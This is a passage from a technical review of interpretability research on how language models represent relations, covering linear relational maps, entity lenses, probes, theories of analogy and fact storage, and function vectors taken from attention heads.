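Their entity lens measures which words a model is ready to produce about a subject before it reads any relation. To apply it to Russia, the researchers put other countries into the prompt "… is known for" and calculated the Jacobian from a middle layer to the final state for each one. They then multiplied Russia's hidden state by these Jacobians, averaged the results, and converted the average into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. In a contrastive version, they first subtracted each of the other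 countries' hidden states from Russia's. This should rank "Kremlin" above "Europe", which also fits Spain and Italy.

For each relation, they then looked up how highly the lens ranked the answer that the model gives when asked. The median rank was about 7 for capitals and about 15,000 for mothers. The lens itself uses no relation, but the researchers need the model's answers to know which tokens to look up. Over 28 relations with named subjects, such as people, countries and companies, these ranks predicted faithfulness with a Spearman correlation of 0.74 for the contrastive version and 0.77 for the plain one.

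Several controls left the correlation of 0.74 almost unchanged. Adjusting for how many subjects share an answer, which might make a relation easier, raised it to 0.76. Also adjusting for how common the answer tokens are raised it to 0.78. When the researchers left out each type of subject in turn, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.80. They also had the model write freely about each subject, and for 14 relations counted how often the correct object came up. Where it came up often, it also tended to be among the lens's top five tokens (ρ = 0.57).

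The lens predicted faithfulness worst for relations with very few or very many possible answers. Faithfulness was higher than predicted for the gender of a name and the continent of a landmark, which have only a few possible answers. It was lower than predicted for fathers, mothers and chief executives, where there are hundreds of answers and nearly every subject has a different one.

The correlation was also positive in six other models, but lower, ranging from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, a simpler method that decodes the subject's hidden state directly, without a Jacobian, predicted faithfulness better than the entity lens. Adding a line break before the prompt raised the contrastive lens's correlation in Qwen3 8B from 0.34 to 0.66. The researchers made this change after seeing the low figure and finding unusually large hidden states at the first position.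 They had a technical reason for it, but the higher figure is still less convincing than one from a prompt chosen in advance.

### Problems in the dataset

Rohweder and colleagues also tested whether the lens predicts which individual facts within a relation suit the linear map, and found that it mostly did not. The correlation within a relation had a median of 0.24 and ranged from −0.40 to 0.66. They attribute this largely to the dataset.

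LRE studies usually score only the first token of an answer, and many answers share the same first token. In the data, 29 of the 69 university names begin with "University", and the model gave that word as its answer for 54 of 91 people. A map that always answered "University" would appear fairly faithful without identifying which university anyone attended. In 6 of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the objects share a first token with another object.

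Some names also lead the model to the wrong subject. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" among its top tokens, apparently because of Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. For the star rho01 Cnc, it produced words about machining, since CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools.

The most serious error concerned the years in which American presidents were born or elected. OLMo's tokenizer puts a separate space token before a year, so the map and the model both predicted a space and matched every time. After the researchers corrected this, faithfulness fell from 100% to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. Without the correction, the main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. The correction was clearly right, but the result should be repeated on a larger set because two of the 28 relations could change it this much.

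The faithfulness scores are also somewhat inflated. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they reported results on, and five relations had fewer than ten test subjects.

### How often a fact occurs in the training data

If the answer has to be prominent in the subject's hidden state, linear maps should work best for facts that appear often in the model's training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this on GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, all of which have public training data. For most of the factual relations, they counted how often each subject and its object occurred in the same stretch of training text.

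They mainly measured causality, because faithfulness can be high when a model gives the same answer to everything, as models do early in training. In OLMo, a relation's causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects occurred together, compared with 0.66 for occurrences of the subject and 0.59 for those of the object. Causality was typically above 90% once that average reached about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Versions of OLMo saved during training followed the same pattern, so causality depended on how often the facts had appeared in training so far rather than on how far training had progressed.

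A model can recall rare facts without a linear map for them. When given examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the linear map's causality was 44%. These stars and constellations occurred together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker correlation between frequency and faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B. It was 0.46 for joint occurrences and 0.57 for occurrences of the object, both below the 0.74 of their lens. They used a different measure of linearity and counted whole documents, so the studies don't contradict each other. Neither study changed the training data to test whether frequency was the cause, so the correlations may partly reflect something else, such as how well known the subjects are.

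The link to frequency is still useful because it allows the maps to be used to estimate what the training data contains. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to estimate how often an object occurs in that data from how well the linear maps work. They trained it only on OLMo and tested it on GPT-J, where 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when it used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities of its answers. Individual estimates could be far off. For example, the program predicted 5,826 occurrences of Princess Diana from the data on Prince William and 131 from the data on Prince Harry, while the true number was 27,094.

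### Matching the model's probabilities

Faithfulness depends only on the top answer. A map that gives "past" a probability of 51% counts as faithful even if the model gives it 99%. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a stricter definition from theoretical work, which requires a linear function of the subject's hidden state to reproduce the model's probabilities for all the relevant answers.

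They extended the idea of a relation to questions about whole sentences, such as which tense a sentence is in or whether it is true. They first recorded the model's probabilities when it had both the question and the sentence. They then trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the hidden state for the sentence alone. Training minimised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the model's probabilities p:

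KL = Σ p log(p/q)

If the model assigns probabilities of 80% to "true" and 20% to "false", and the probe assigns 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.04. If the probe assigns 50% to each, the divergence is 0.19. It is zero only when the two distributions match exactly.

The researchers used F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, to score how well the probe's top answers matched the model's. At a middle layer, the score was above 0.9 for tense and truth in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For identifying a sentence's language from 20 options, it was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. Llama was poor at telling opinions from facts, yet the probe matched its answers with a score of 0.88. The method therefore measures how well the probe predicts the model's answers, right or wrong.

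LREs came close to the probe only on truth. Valer and colleagues conclude that LREs miss linear structure that their probe detects. They may be right, but the two methods used different prompts, and with the LRE prompts the models sometimes gave nearly the same answer to everything. The probe also learned from thousands of sentences, while an LRE uses only a few, so the probe may have learned part of the task from those sentences rather than detected it in the model.

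Rewording the question had a limited effect in Llama and a larger one in Gemma. Asking in Italian what language a sentence was in lowered Llama's score by about 7 points. Gemma's score fell by an average of 12.5 points for Italian and Spanish. Changing the answers from "true" and "false" to "valid" and "invalid" or "yes" and "no" had little effect on Llama at any layer but a considerable effect on Gemma, especially in the early layers. LREs for facts were also stable. When Hernandez and colleagues tried four wordings for capitals, faithfulness stayed between 84% and 87%.

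### Where a map holds its relation

An LRE consists of a matrix and a constant b. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested the matrix without b. Their word pairs came from BATS, the collection on which Ushio and colleagues tested RelBERT. For 14 relations between word forms in GPT-J, the matrix alone had a faithfulness of 90%, compared with 95% for the full LRE. For the other relations, such as facts and word meanings, faithfulness was 40% with the matrix alone and 61% with the full LRE.

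Xia and Kalita found a similar contrast in other languages with Llama-7B. Over German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone reached 56% on plurals and the full map 68%. On the colours of things, the matrix alone reached 19% and the full map 70%, while adding only the constant to the subject's hidden state reached 45%. The matrix therefore accounts for most of the accuracy on plurals, whereas the constant seems to account for much of it on colours, perhaps by making colour words more likely in general. Some of the success with word forms could come from copying the beginning of the word, but they report that the maps preferred the correct full form to the bare stem.

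Rohweder and colleagues tested the matrix and the constant by swapping them between relations. They took 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city, such as Australia, and combined the constant for "capital" with the matrix for "largest city". For Australia, the result should be Sydney if the matrix held the relation and Canberra if the constant did. They did the same with athletes' sports and positions. The table shows how many answers were correct for the relation that supplied the constant.

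| Relation of the constant | Subjects | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Entity lens instead of matrix | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The constant determined most answers. The matrix supplied information about the subject, but a matrix from another relation did this almost as well. The entity lens, calculated without using any relation, worked well as a substitute with athletes but poorly with countries. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers chose β after seeing an earlier version of the test that used many of the same subjects.

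This result explains much of what Christ and colleagues observed. If the matrix mostly passes on information about the subject, and the constant makes one kind of answer more likely, the maps for two relations with the same kind of answer should be largely interchangeable. The result also shows that "country of X" is too coarse a description of what maps can do, because the constant could still distinguish capitals from largest cities, even though both are cities. The constant does not always encode the relation, because the matrix can usually turn a word into its plural without it.

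The subject's hidden state strongly affects whether a linear map works. It contains facts about the subject before the model reads the relation, and linear maps work better for facts that appear often in text. Even within one relation, the map for capitals was right for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which appear less often.

The relation also matters. The lens ranked the answers for fathers higher than those for currencies, yet faithfulness was 7% for fathers and 40% for currencies, probably because a map for fathers has to distinguish hundreds of names. If only the subject's state mattered, the lens should also predict which facts within a relation are easy to decode, but it mostly failed to. Errors in the dataset could explain that failure, but this is still a conjecture.

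The evidence best supports the view that the subject's state determines whether the answer is prominent enough to find, while the relation determines which answer the map selects and how many others it has to rule out. The hardest test would compare the mother and father relations, since both apply to the same people and both have personal names as answers. Rohweder and colleagues could not run this test because the linear maps for these two relations almost never produce the right name.

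## Mathematical accounts of why relations become readable

Researchers have found parallelograms and linear maps in models trained to predict text, at least for some relations, even though this training does not directly reward either. Three theories offer explanations for this structure, and a fourth addresses whether it reflects what a model has learned or is an accident of its parameters. The proofs in all four apply to simplified models, so the theories' value depends on how closely real models meet the assumptions.

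### From word counts to parallelograms

Word2vec learns two vectors for each word i: wᵢ for the word itself and cᵢ for its appearances as a neighbour of other words. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that training reaches its optimum when

wᵢ · cⱼ = PMI(i, j) − log k, with PMI(i, j) = log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ]

Here k is the number of random word pairs that training uses for each real one. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance. With logarithms to base 2, a PMI of 3 means the words occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, and −1 means half as often. Each word has a list of PMI values, one for every possible neighbour, and its vector is a compressed version of that list.

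Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, derive the parallelogram from these lists. The values below are invented.

| Word | PMI with "throne" | PMI with "she" | PMI with "bee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| king | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| queen | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| king − man + woman | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last row matches "queen" for "throne" and "she" but not for "bee". To describe when the match is good, Allen and Hospedales define a paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if they make every neighbouring word about equally likely. On their definition, man:king::woman:queen is an analogy if {woman, king} paraphrases {man, queen}. They then prove that, for the PMI lists,

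queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error

For a neighbour c, the paraphrase error is log [ p(c | man, queen) / p(c | woman, king) ]. The dependence error arises because the words in each set do not occur independently. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, shows that the PMI of a set {a, b} with c is PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) plus a term for this dependence. In an analogy, the dependence terms for the two sets can cancel if the words within each set depend on each other in a similar way. The constant log k also cancels, because each side has two words.

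The proof assumes that any small set of words has some chance of occurring together, and that the compression from lists to vectors roughly preserves addition. Compression by least squares preserves it exactly. Word2vec's compression is non-linear, and Allen and Hospedales assume without proof that it preserves addition well enough.

The equation holds for any four words if the errors are large enough, so it explains parallelograms only where the errors are small. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) found that the relation between PMI and word2vec vectors was somewhat linear, perhaps enough for the assumption about compression. But the paraphrase error was very large for analogies that passed the standard completion test. The errors may partly cancel or disappear in the compression. These analogies may also have passed without forming good parallelograms, since the test excludes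 the input words.

The theory cannot cover opposites in general either, because swapping the words in a pair reverses the difference vector but not the relation.

*Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) makes the weaker claim that the two difference vectors are parallel but may differ in length. It argues that contrastive training, the general kind of training used for RelBERT, is enough to make them parallel. Both derivations concern models with one fixed vector per word, so they do not apply directly to hidden states.

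### Binding words to roles

A vector for a whole sentence has to record who did what. Adding up the vectors for the words is not enough, because "the doctor will help the student" and "the student will help the doctor" would have the same sum. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models combine each word, or filler, with a vector for its role, such as subject or object:

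h = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The product f ⊗ r is a table that contains every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. Suppose that doctor is (1, 2), student is (3, 0), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences have these representations:

| Sentence | Plain sum | Subject ⊗ role | Object ⊗ role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor will help the student | (4, 2) | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (3, 3), (0, 0) | (4, 3), (2, 0) |
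| The student will help the doctor | (4, 2) | (3, 0), (0, 0) | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (4, 1), (2, 2) |

The last three columns list the two rows of each table. Taking the dot product of each row of the total with (1, −1) recovers the subject, because this vector has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The first sentence gives (1, 2), which is doctor, and the second gives (3, 0), which is student. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Because the calculation is linear, the theory also explains why linear probes can recover words from hidden states.

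Replacing doctor with lawyer as the subject changes the total by (lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject, whatever the object is. Because this difference is the same in every sentence, the totals form a parallelogram.

Zhang and McCoy tested this on small recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time. The networks were trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. One analogy, shortened here to three numbers, is ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩. The correct sequence ranked first in 99.2% of cases, even though the researchers did not exclude the input sequences from the candidate answers.

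They also used sentences of the form "the doctor will help the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted filler vectors, role vectors and a matrix that converts their combination to match the vectors from three sentence-embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector) and three language models. For the language models, they used the final hidden state at the full stop. The table shows R², the share of the variation in new examples that the fitted structure explains.

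| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Six recurrent networks (average) | Number sequences | 0.94 |
| ModernBERT | Sentence embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Sentence embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Sentence embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.64 |

Analogies worked at least as well with the fitted differences as with the models' own vectors. In ModernBERT, the difference for a given change of subject had an average cosine of 0.89 between sentences. The fit was worse for the language models, leaving 26% to 36% of the variation unexplained even though every sentence had the same form.

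A high R² is also weaker evidence for binding than it seems. Each filler vector had at least 128 entries and there were only 82 words, so the procedure could in effect give each word an unrelated vector for each role. The fit therefore tests whether the contributions of subject, verb and object add up, which is enough to produce the analogies, but not whether "doctor" has the same filler vector as a subject and as an object. A better test leaves some combinations of word and role out of the fitting, and Zhang and McCoy report that the fitted structure generalised to these.

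The experiments concern words in sentence positions, not relations between word meanings. To explain hot:cold::big:small, one could bind "temperature" or "size" to one role and "high" or "low" to another. The differences cold − hot and small − big would then both equal (low − high) ⊗ the second role. The experiments do not test whether models divide word meanings this way.

### A subject as the sum of its attributes

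Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, apply a similar idea to facts. In their theoretical setting, there are N subjects and R relations, and each relation matches every subject with a different, randomly chosen answer. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store all these facts with subject vectors of length

d = 6R log N + 1

The width of its feed-forward block also needs to grow only in proportion to R log N, so squaring the number of subjects roughly doubles the width required.

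In their construction, a subject's vector is the sum of its attributes, and the relation selects one of them. Suppose the first two entries are for birthplace, with (1, 0) for London and (0, 1) for Warsaw. The last two are for occupation, with (1, 0) for physicist and (0, 1) for novelist. Marie Curie's vector is then

(0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The relation "was born in" could select the birthplace by subtracting 5 from both occupation entries, which gives (0, 1, −4, −5). The feed-forward block then sets negative values to zero, leaving (0, 1, 0, 0), which represents Warsaw. "Worked as" would subtract 5 from the birthplace entries, leaving (0, 0, 1, 0) after the same step, which represents physicist.

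The feed-forward block needs no facts about Curie, so the same block works for every subject. For any one relation, the model can get from the subject to the answer by reading just one part of the vector. That step is linear, which would explain why LREs can work.

In earlier theories, the parameters of the attention and feed-forward blocks store the facts, so the number of parameters in those blocks must grow in proportion to N × R. Ravfogel and colleagues' construction needs a similar total number of parameters, but most of them are in the subject vectors.

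They also trained small transformers on 4,096 subjects to see whether training finds this solution. When the subject vectors were learned, 128 entries were enough for perfect recall of 16 relations, compared with 512 when the vectors were random and fixed. A linear map for each relation recovered the attributes almost perfectly from the learned vectors but did no better than chance on the fixed ones. They then froze a trained network, invented new facts and calculated subject vectors to encode them. The network answered many questions about the new facts correctly, so its feed-forward block had learned a general way to select attributes.

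The theory also predicts a particular kind of error when the vectors are too short. In networks with 24 to 48 entries per vector, 78% to 84% of errors were another attribute of the right subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

Chains of relations, such as "the mother of the wife of x", are harder to answer than single relations. To answer in one pass, either the subject's vector would have to contain an answer for every possible chain, or the feed-forward blocks would have to store the facts themselves. Ten relations give 1,000 possible three-step chains. If the model writes out each intermediate person, it can look up that person's vector for the next step, so the vectors need to be only slightly longer than for single relations.

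Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five real language models. Each probe took the hidden state at the end of a subject's name and predicted the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. The table shows the scores at the best layer, averaged over the models.

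| Subjects | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| People | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.44 |

For people, the score was already 0.44 before the first layer, where the probe has only the vector for the last token of the name. Most of that presumably comes from common answers and from what a surname suggests about nationality, so the rise to 0.69 better indicates what the layers add.

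The researchers repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to known facts, using only facts that the models could recall. In three models, the probes' top answer was correct 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer.

These results show that many attributes are linearly decodable, but not that the models select them in the way the theory describes. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from real models is only correlational. The theory also treats all relations alike, so it does not explain why linear maps work well for capitals and badly for fathers. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that the theory may apply only from the middle layers onwards, once earlier layers have added facts to the subject's hidden state.

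### All models or none

Two models can have different parameters and still give exactly the same outputs, so a linear structure in one of them might be absent from the other. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, ask which linear properties such models must share. They describe a language model by

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where f(x) is the final hidden state for a text x, g(y) is the unembedding vector of a token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. The outputs depend only on the dot products. If one multiplies every hidden state by an invertible matrix B, and every unembedding vector by the transpose of B's inverse, the probabilities stay the same.

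In the example below, the first entry of the second model's hidden states is three times as large as in the first model, and the first entry of its unembedding vector is a third as large.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state a | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Hidden state b | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Hidden state c | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Unembedding vector of a token | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1) |
| Token's logits for a, b and c | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
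| Cosine of a and b | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cosine of a and c | 0.71 | 0.32 |

The logits are identical, but a is more similar to c in Model 1 and to b in Model 2.

Linear relations are not affected in this way. Let s be a text, such as a sentence, and q a question about it, such as "What language is this?". Marconato and colleagues call q linear if a matrix A and a constant vector d exist such that, for every text s,

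f(s followed by q) = A f(s) + d

Their full definition requires this only for the part of the space that is relevant to the answers. In a second model with hidden states f′ = Bf,

f′(s followed by q) = B(A f(s) + d) = (BAB⁻¹) f′(s) + Bd

This is also linear, with a different matrix and constant. The same argument works in reverse, so models with the same outputs either all have the property or all lack it.

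The argument requires a matrix B that connects the two models. Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that such a matrix exists if both models have vectors of the same length and one of them meets a "diversity condition", meaning that its hidden states span the whole space and so do the differences between its unembedding vectors. Marconato and colleagues proved a more general result that requires neither equal lengths nor the diversity condition. In their result, only the parts of the vectors that affect the dot products have to correspond, and the rest can differ in any way. The all-or-none theorem then holds if the linear relation lies within the parts that affect the outputs.

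They also prove that parallel differences between unembedding vectors leave a trace in the outputs. Within the part that matters, easy − easiest is parallel to lucky − luckiest exactly when

log [ p(easy) / p(easiest) ] = β log [ p(lucky) / p(luckiest) ]

with the same non-zero β after every possible text. In principle, one could test this from the probabilities alone, without access to the model's parameters.

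The theorem applies only to models that give identical probabilities for every text. Separately trained models will not match exactly, and the theorem does not guarantee that models with nearly equal outputs have nearly equal structure. It also concerns final hidden states, whereas LREs usually start from a middle layer. Rohweder and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to think that linear relations reflect what a model has learned. This inference is reasonable for final states but would need a further argument for middle layers.

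The theorem does not explain why linear relations appear, and it does not fully account for the regularity that researchers observe. Plots of the directions in which vectors vary most often show parallel differences, although the theory allows large variation in other directions that would hide them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the choice of vector length, the architecture or the training method may favour some of the possible solutions.

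### What outputs alone can settle

The table sorts the structures that researchers measure by whether a model's outputs determine them.

| Structure | Determined by the outputs? |
|---|---|
| A linear map between final states with and without a question | Yes, under the theorem's conditions |
| A linear probe on final states that matches the model's answer probabilities | Yes, if it follows from such a map |
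| Parallel differences between unembedding vectors | Only within the part that affects the outputs |
| Cosines, nearest neighbours, and RSA or CKA scores | No |
| Structure in the middle layers | No |

A claim that two relations are similar because their vectors have a high cosine therefore depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its states, and on the choice of cosine as the measure. Such claims can still be informative, because real models are more alike than the theory requires. For example, Schiekiera and colleagues found that nouns with similar hidden states in one model largely have similar hidden states in others. But the evidence for these claims has to come from such comparisons or from interventions, because the same model outputs are compatible with quite different cosines.

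Christ and colleagues avoided this problem by applying one relation's linear map to another relation's subjects. Rewriting a middle layer's states in different coordinates, and adjusting the later layers to match, would change the map's matrix but not its answers.

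## Relation vectors taken from attention heads

Many language models continue the prompt "hot:cold, big:small, clean:" with "dirty", although no word in the prompt names the relation. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Only attention heads can bring information about the examples to the last position, where the model computes its answer. Researchers have therefore looked for relations in the outputs of individual heads, and have added those outputs to the model's activations on other prompts to see whether its answers change.

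### Building a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first ran GPT-J on many prompts containing examples of opposites and averaged the hidden states at the last token, at layer 12. When they added this average to the hidden state for a new word with no examples before it, GPT-J answered with the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. The average therefore contains some information about the task, along with much else. They went on to find the attention heads that supply the task information.

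They used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run and measures how the output changes. For opposites, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on intact prompts that it answers correctly, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Run it on corrupted prompts, in which the answers are shuffled ("hot:small, big:cold, clean:"). The model is now less likely to produce "dirty".
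3. During the corrupted run, replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measure the change in the probability of "dirty".
4. Repeat this for every head, and average each head's effect over many prompts and tasks.
5. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

The sum is the function vector for "opposite of". If a corrupted prompt gives "dirty" a probability of 5%, and restoring one head raises it to 12%, that head's effect on this prompt is 0.07. In symbols, with p̃ for the corrupted prompt and ā for a head's average output on intact prompts,

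effect of head h = P(dirty | p̃, with h set to āₕ) − P(dirty | p̃)

v = Σ āₕ, over the top-ranked heads

Todd and colleagues built each function vector from ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, and used 100 heads for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They ranked heads by their average effect over all tasks, so within each model every function vector comes from the same heads, and only the heads' outputs differ between tasks. In GPT-J these heads are mostly in the early and middle layers and attend mainly to the example answers, such as "cold" and "small".

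Other papers vary the procedure. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) computes a function vector from a single prompt instead of averaging over many. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads without patching, by how far their outputs on a task differ from a prediction of their average behaviour. When the selection was repeated with different prompts, seven to ten of the ten heads stayed the same. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* extends the approach to models that process images, and reports that roughly ten components out of thousands carry most of the information about a relation such as "above" or "holding".

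### What an antonym vector does

Todd and colleagues added function vectors to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six tasks: opposites, country capitals, French translations, past tenses, plurals and capitalization.

| Model | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J alone | 39.1 | 5.5 |
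| GPT-J with the average hidden state | 79.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J with the function vector | 90.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2 70B alone | 52.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 70B with the function vector | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The test included only words that the model gets right when it has ten intact examples, so the scores measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. For opposites alone, GPT-J reached 48.2% without examples.

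The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of [word], I usually", GPT-J never produced the word's opposite within five tokens. With the vector, it did so 61.1% of the time. Even when the prompt called for a synonym, the vector raised the share of opposites from 2.4% to 52.7%.

A single antonym vector can turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", whereas a difference vector such as cold − hot works in only one direction. The antonym vector works both ways because later layers compute the answer. The effect of function vectors fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, and they conclude that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow. The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes heads whose weights map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". Such heads could produce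 the answers when an antonym vector is added, though this connection is a conjecture.

Todd and colleagues tested the simpler explanation that a function vector just makes certain words more likely. They multiplied each vector by the unembedding to see which words it promotes. The top words for capitals were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and for opposites they were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". They then built new vectors that promote the same top 100 words to the same degree. For opposites, the new vector's accuracy was only 4.8%, so the original must do more than promote those words. For capitals, the new vector's accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the original, so making city names more likely may account for a good part of the original's success.

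Some function vectors form parallelograms. Given a list of countries, one task is to repeat the first, another is to repeat the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the three vectors to get one for the capital of the last country:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

In GPT-J, this vector gave the right answer 60% of the time. Prompting with ten examples of the task gave 32%, and a function vector made from such examples gave 15%. When the task was to give the opposite of the last word, the same sum reached only 7%, compared with 25% for ten examples, so the arithmetic works only for some tasks.

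### The same relation in another format

If a function vector represents "opposite of", it should be much the same however the prompt presents the relation. Todd and colleagues tried 20 templates with different labels and punctuation, and the vectors still worked. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) varied the prompts more, presenting opposites and categories (table:furniture) in English, in another language, and as multiple-choice questions that the model answers with the letter of one of four options. In Llama 3.1, the function vectors from the English and foreign-language prompts fell into groups by relation, but those from the multiple-choice prompts formed a separate group that mixed opposites and categories.

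*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) extended the study to seven relations: opposites, categories, causes and effects, synonyms, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice), with 50 prompts per combination, 1,050 in all. The models were Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 7 and 72 billion. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (cosine close to 0) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

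The multiple-choice prompts still formed a separate group when the model had to answer with a word, so answering with letters does not explain the difference. The use of different heads does not explain it either, because three heads were among the ten most effective in every format, and their outputs for a given relation were also nearly orthogonal between the two types of question.

Opiełka and colleagues infer that a function vector encodes something like "opposite of, in multiple-choice format" and has no linear component for "opposite of" that would show up in cosines between formats. But a cosine can miss a small shared component, as may have happened with Gawin's BERT vectors. For example, if the vector for open-ended opposites were (10, 0, 1) and the vector for multiple-choice opposites were (0, 10, 1), their cosine would be about 0.01, but a later layer that used only the third entry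 would get the same value from both.

One of their own experiments suggests that nearly orthogonal vectors can have similar effects. They averaged head outputs over prompts in one format and patched the averages into corrupted prompts in another format. The table shows the largest average effect of any single head in Llama 3.1 70B.

| Outputs from | Patched into | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
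| French open-ended | English open-ended | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | English open-ended | 0.23 |
| English open-ended | French open-ended | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | French open-ended | 0.12 |
| English open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| French open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

Patching in outputs from multiple-choice prompts helped the model answer open-ended questions, while patching in the other direction did almost nothing. The format matters, but the representations are less separate in use than one would expect from their low cosine similarities.

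A prompt can also specify a relation without examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the procedure to other kinds of prompts. According to Opiełka and colleagues, it found that different prompting methods produce different causal representations of a task.

### Heads that group prompts by relation

Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to find heads that respond to the relation whatever the prompt's format. For each head, they computed the cosines between its outputs for different prompts, then correlated them with a target table containing 1 where two prompts have the same relation and 0 where they don't. A head scores highly if its outputs for opposites are similar across English, French and multiple-choice prompts, and unlike its outputs for plurals. The sum of the best-scoring heads'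 outputs is a concept vector.

In the 2025 study, which used three heads, concept vectors for the same relation had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors grouped prompts mainly by surface form with one example and mainly by relation with two. Grouping by relation became stronger and the models' accuracy rose up to about five examples.

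Concept vectors and function vectors are made up of heads in similar layers, but mostly different ones. The table from the 2026 study shows how many heads the two rankings share.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

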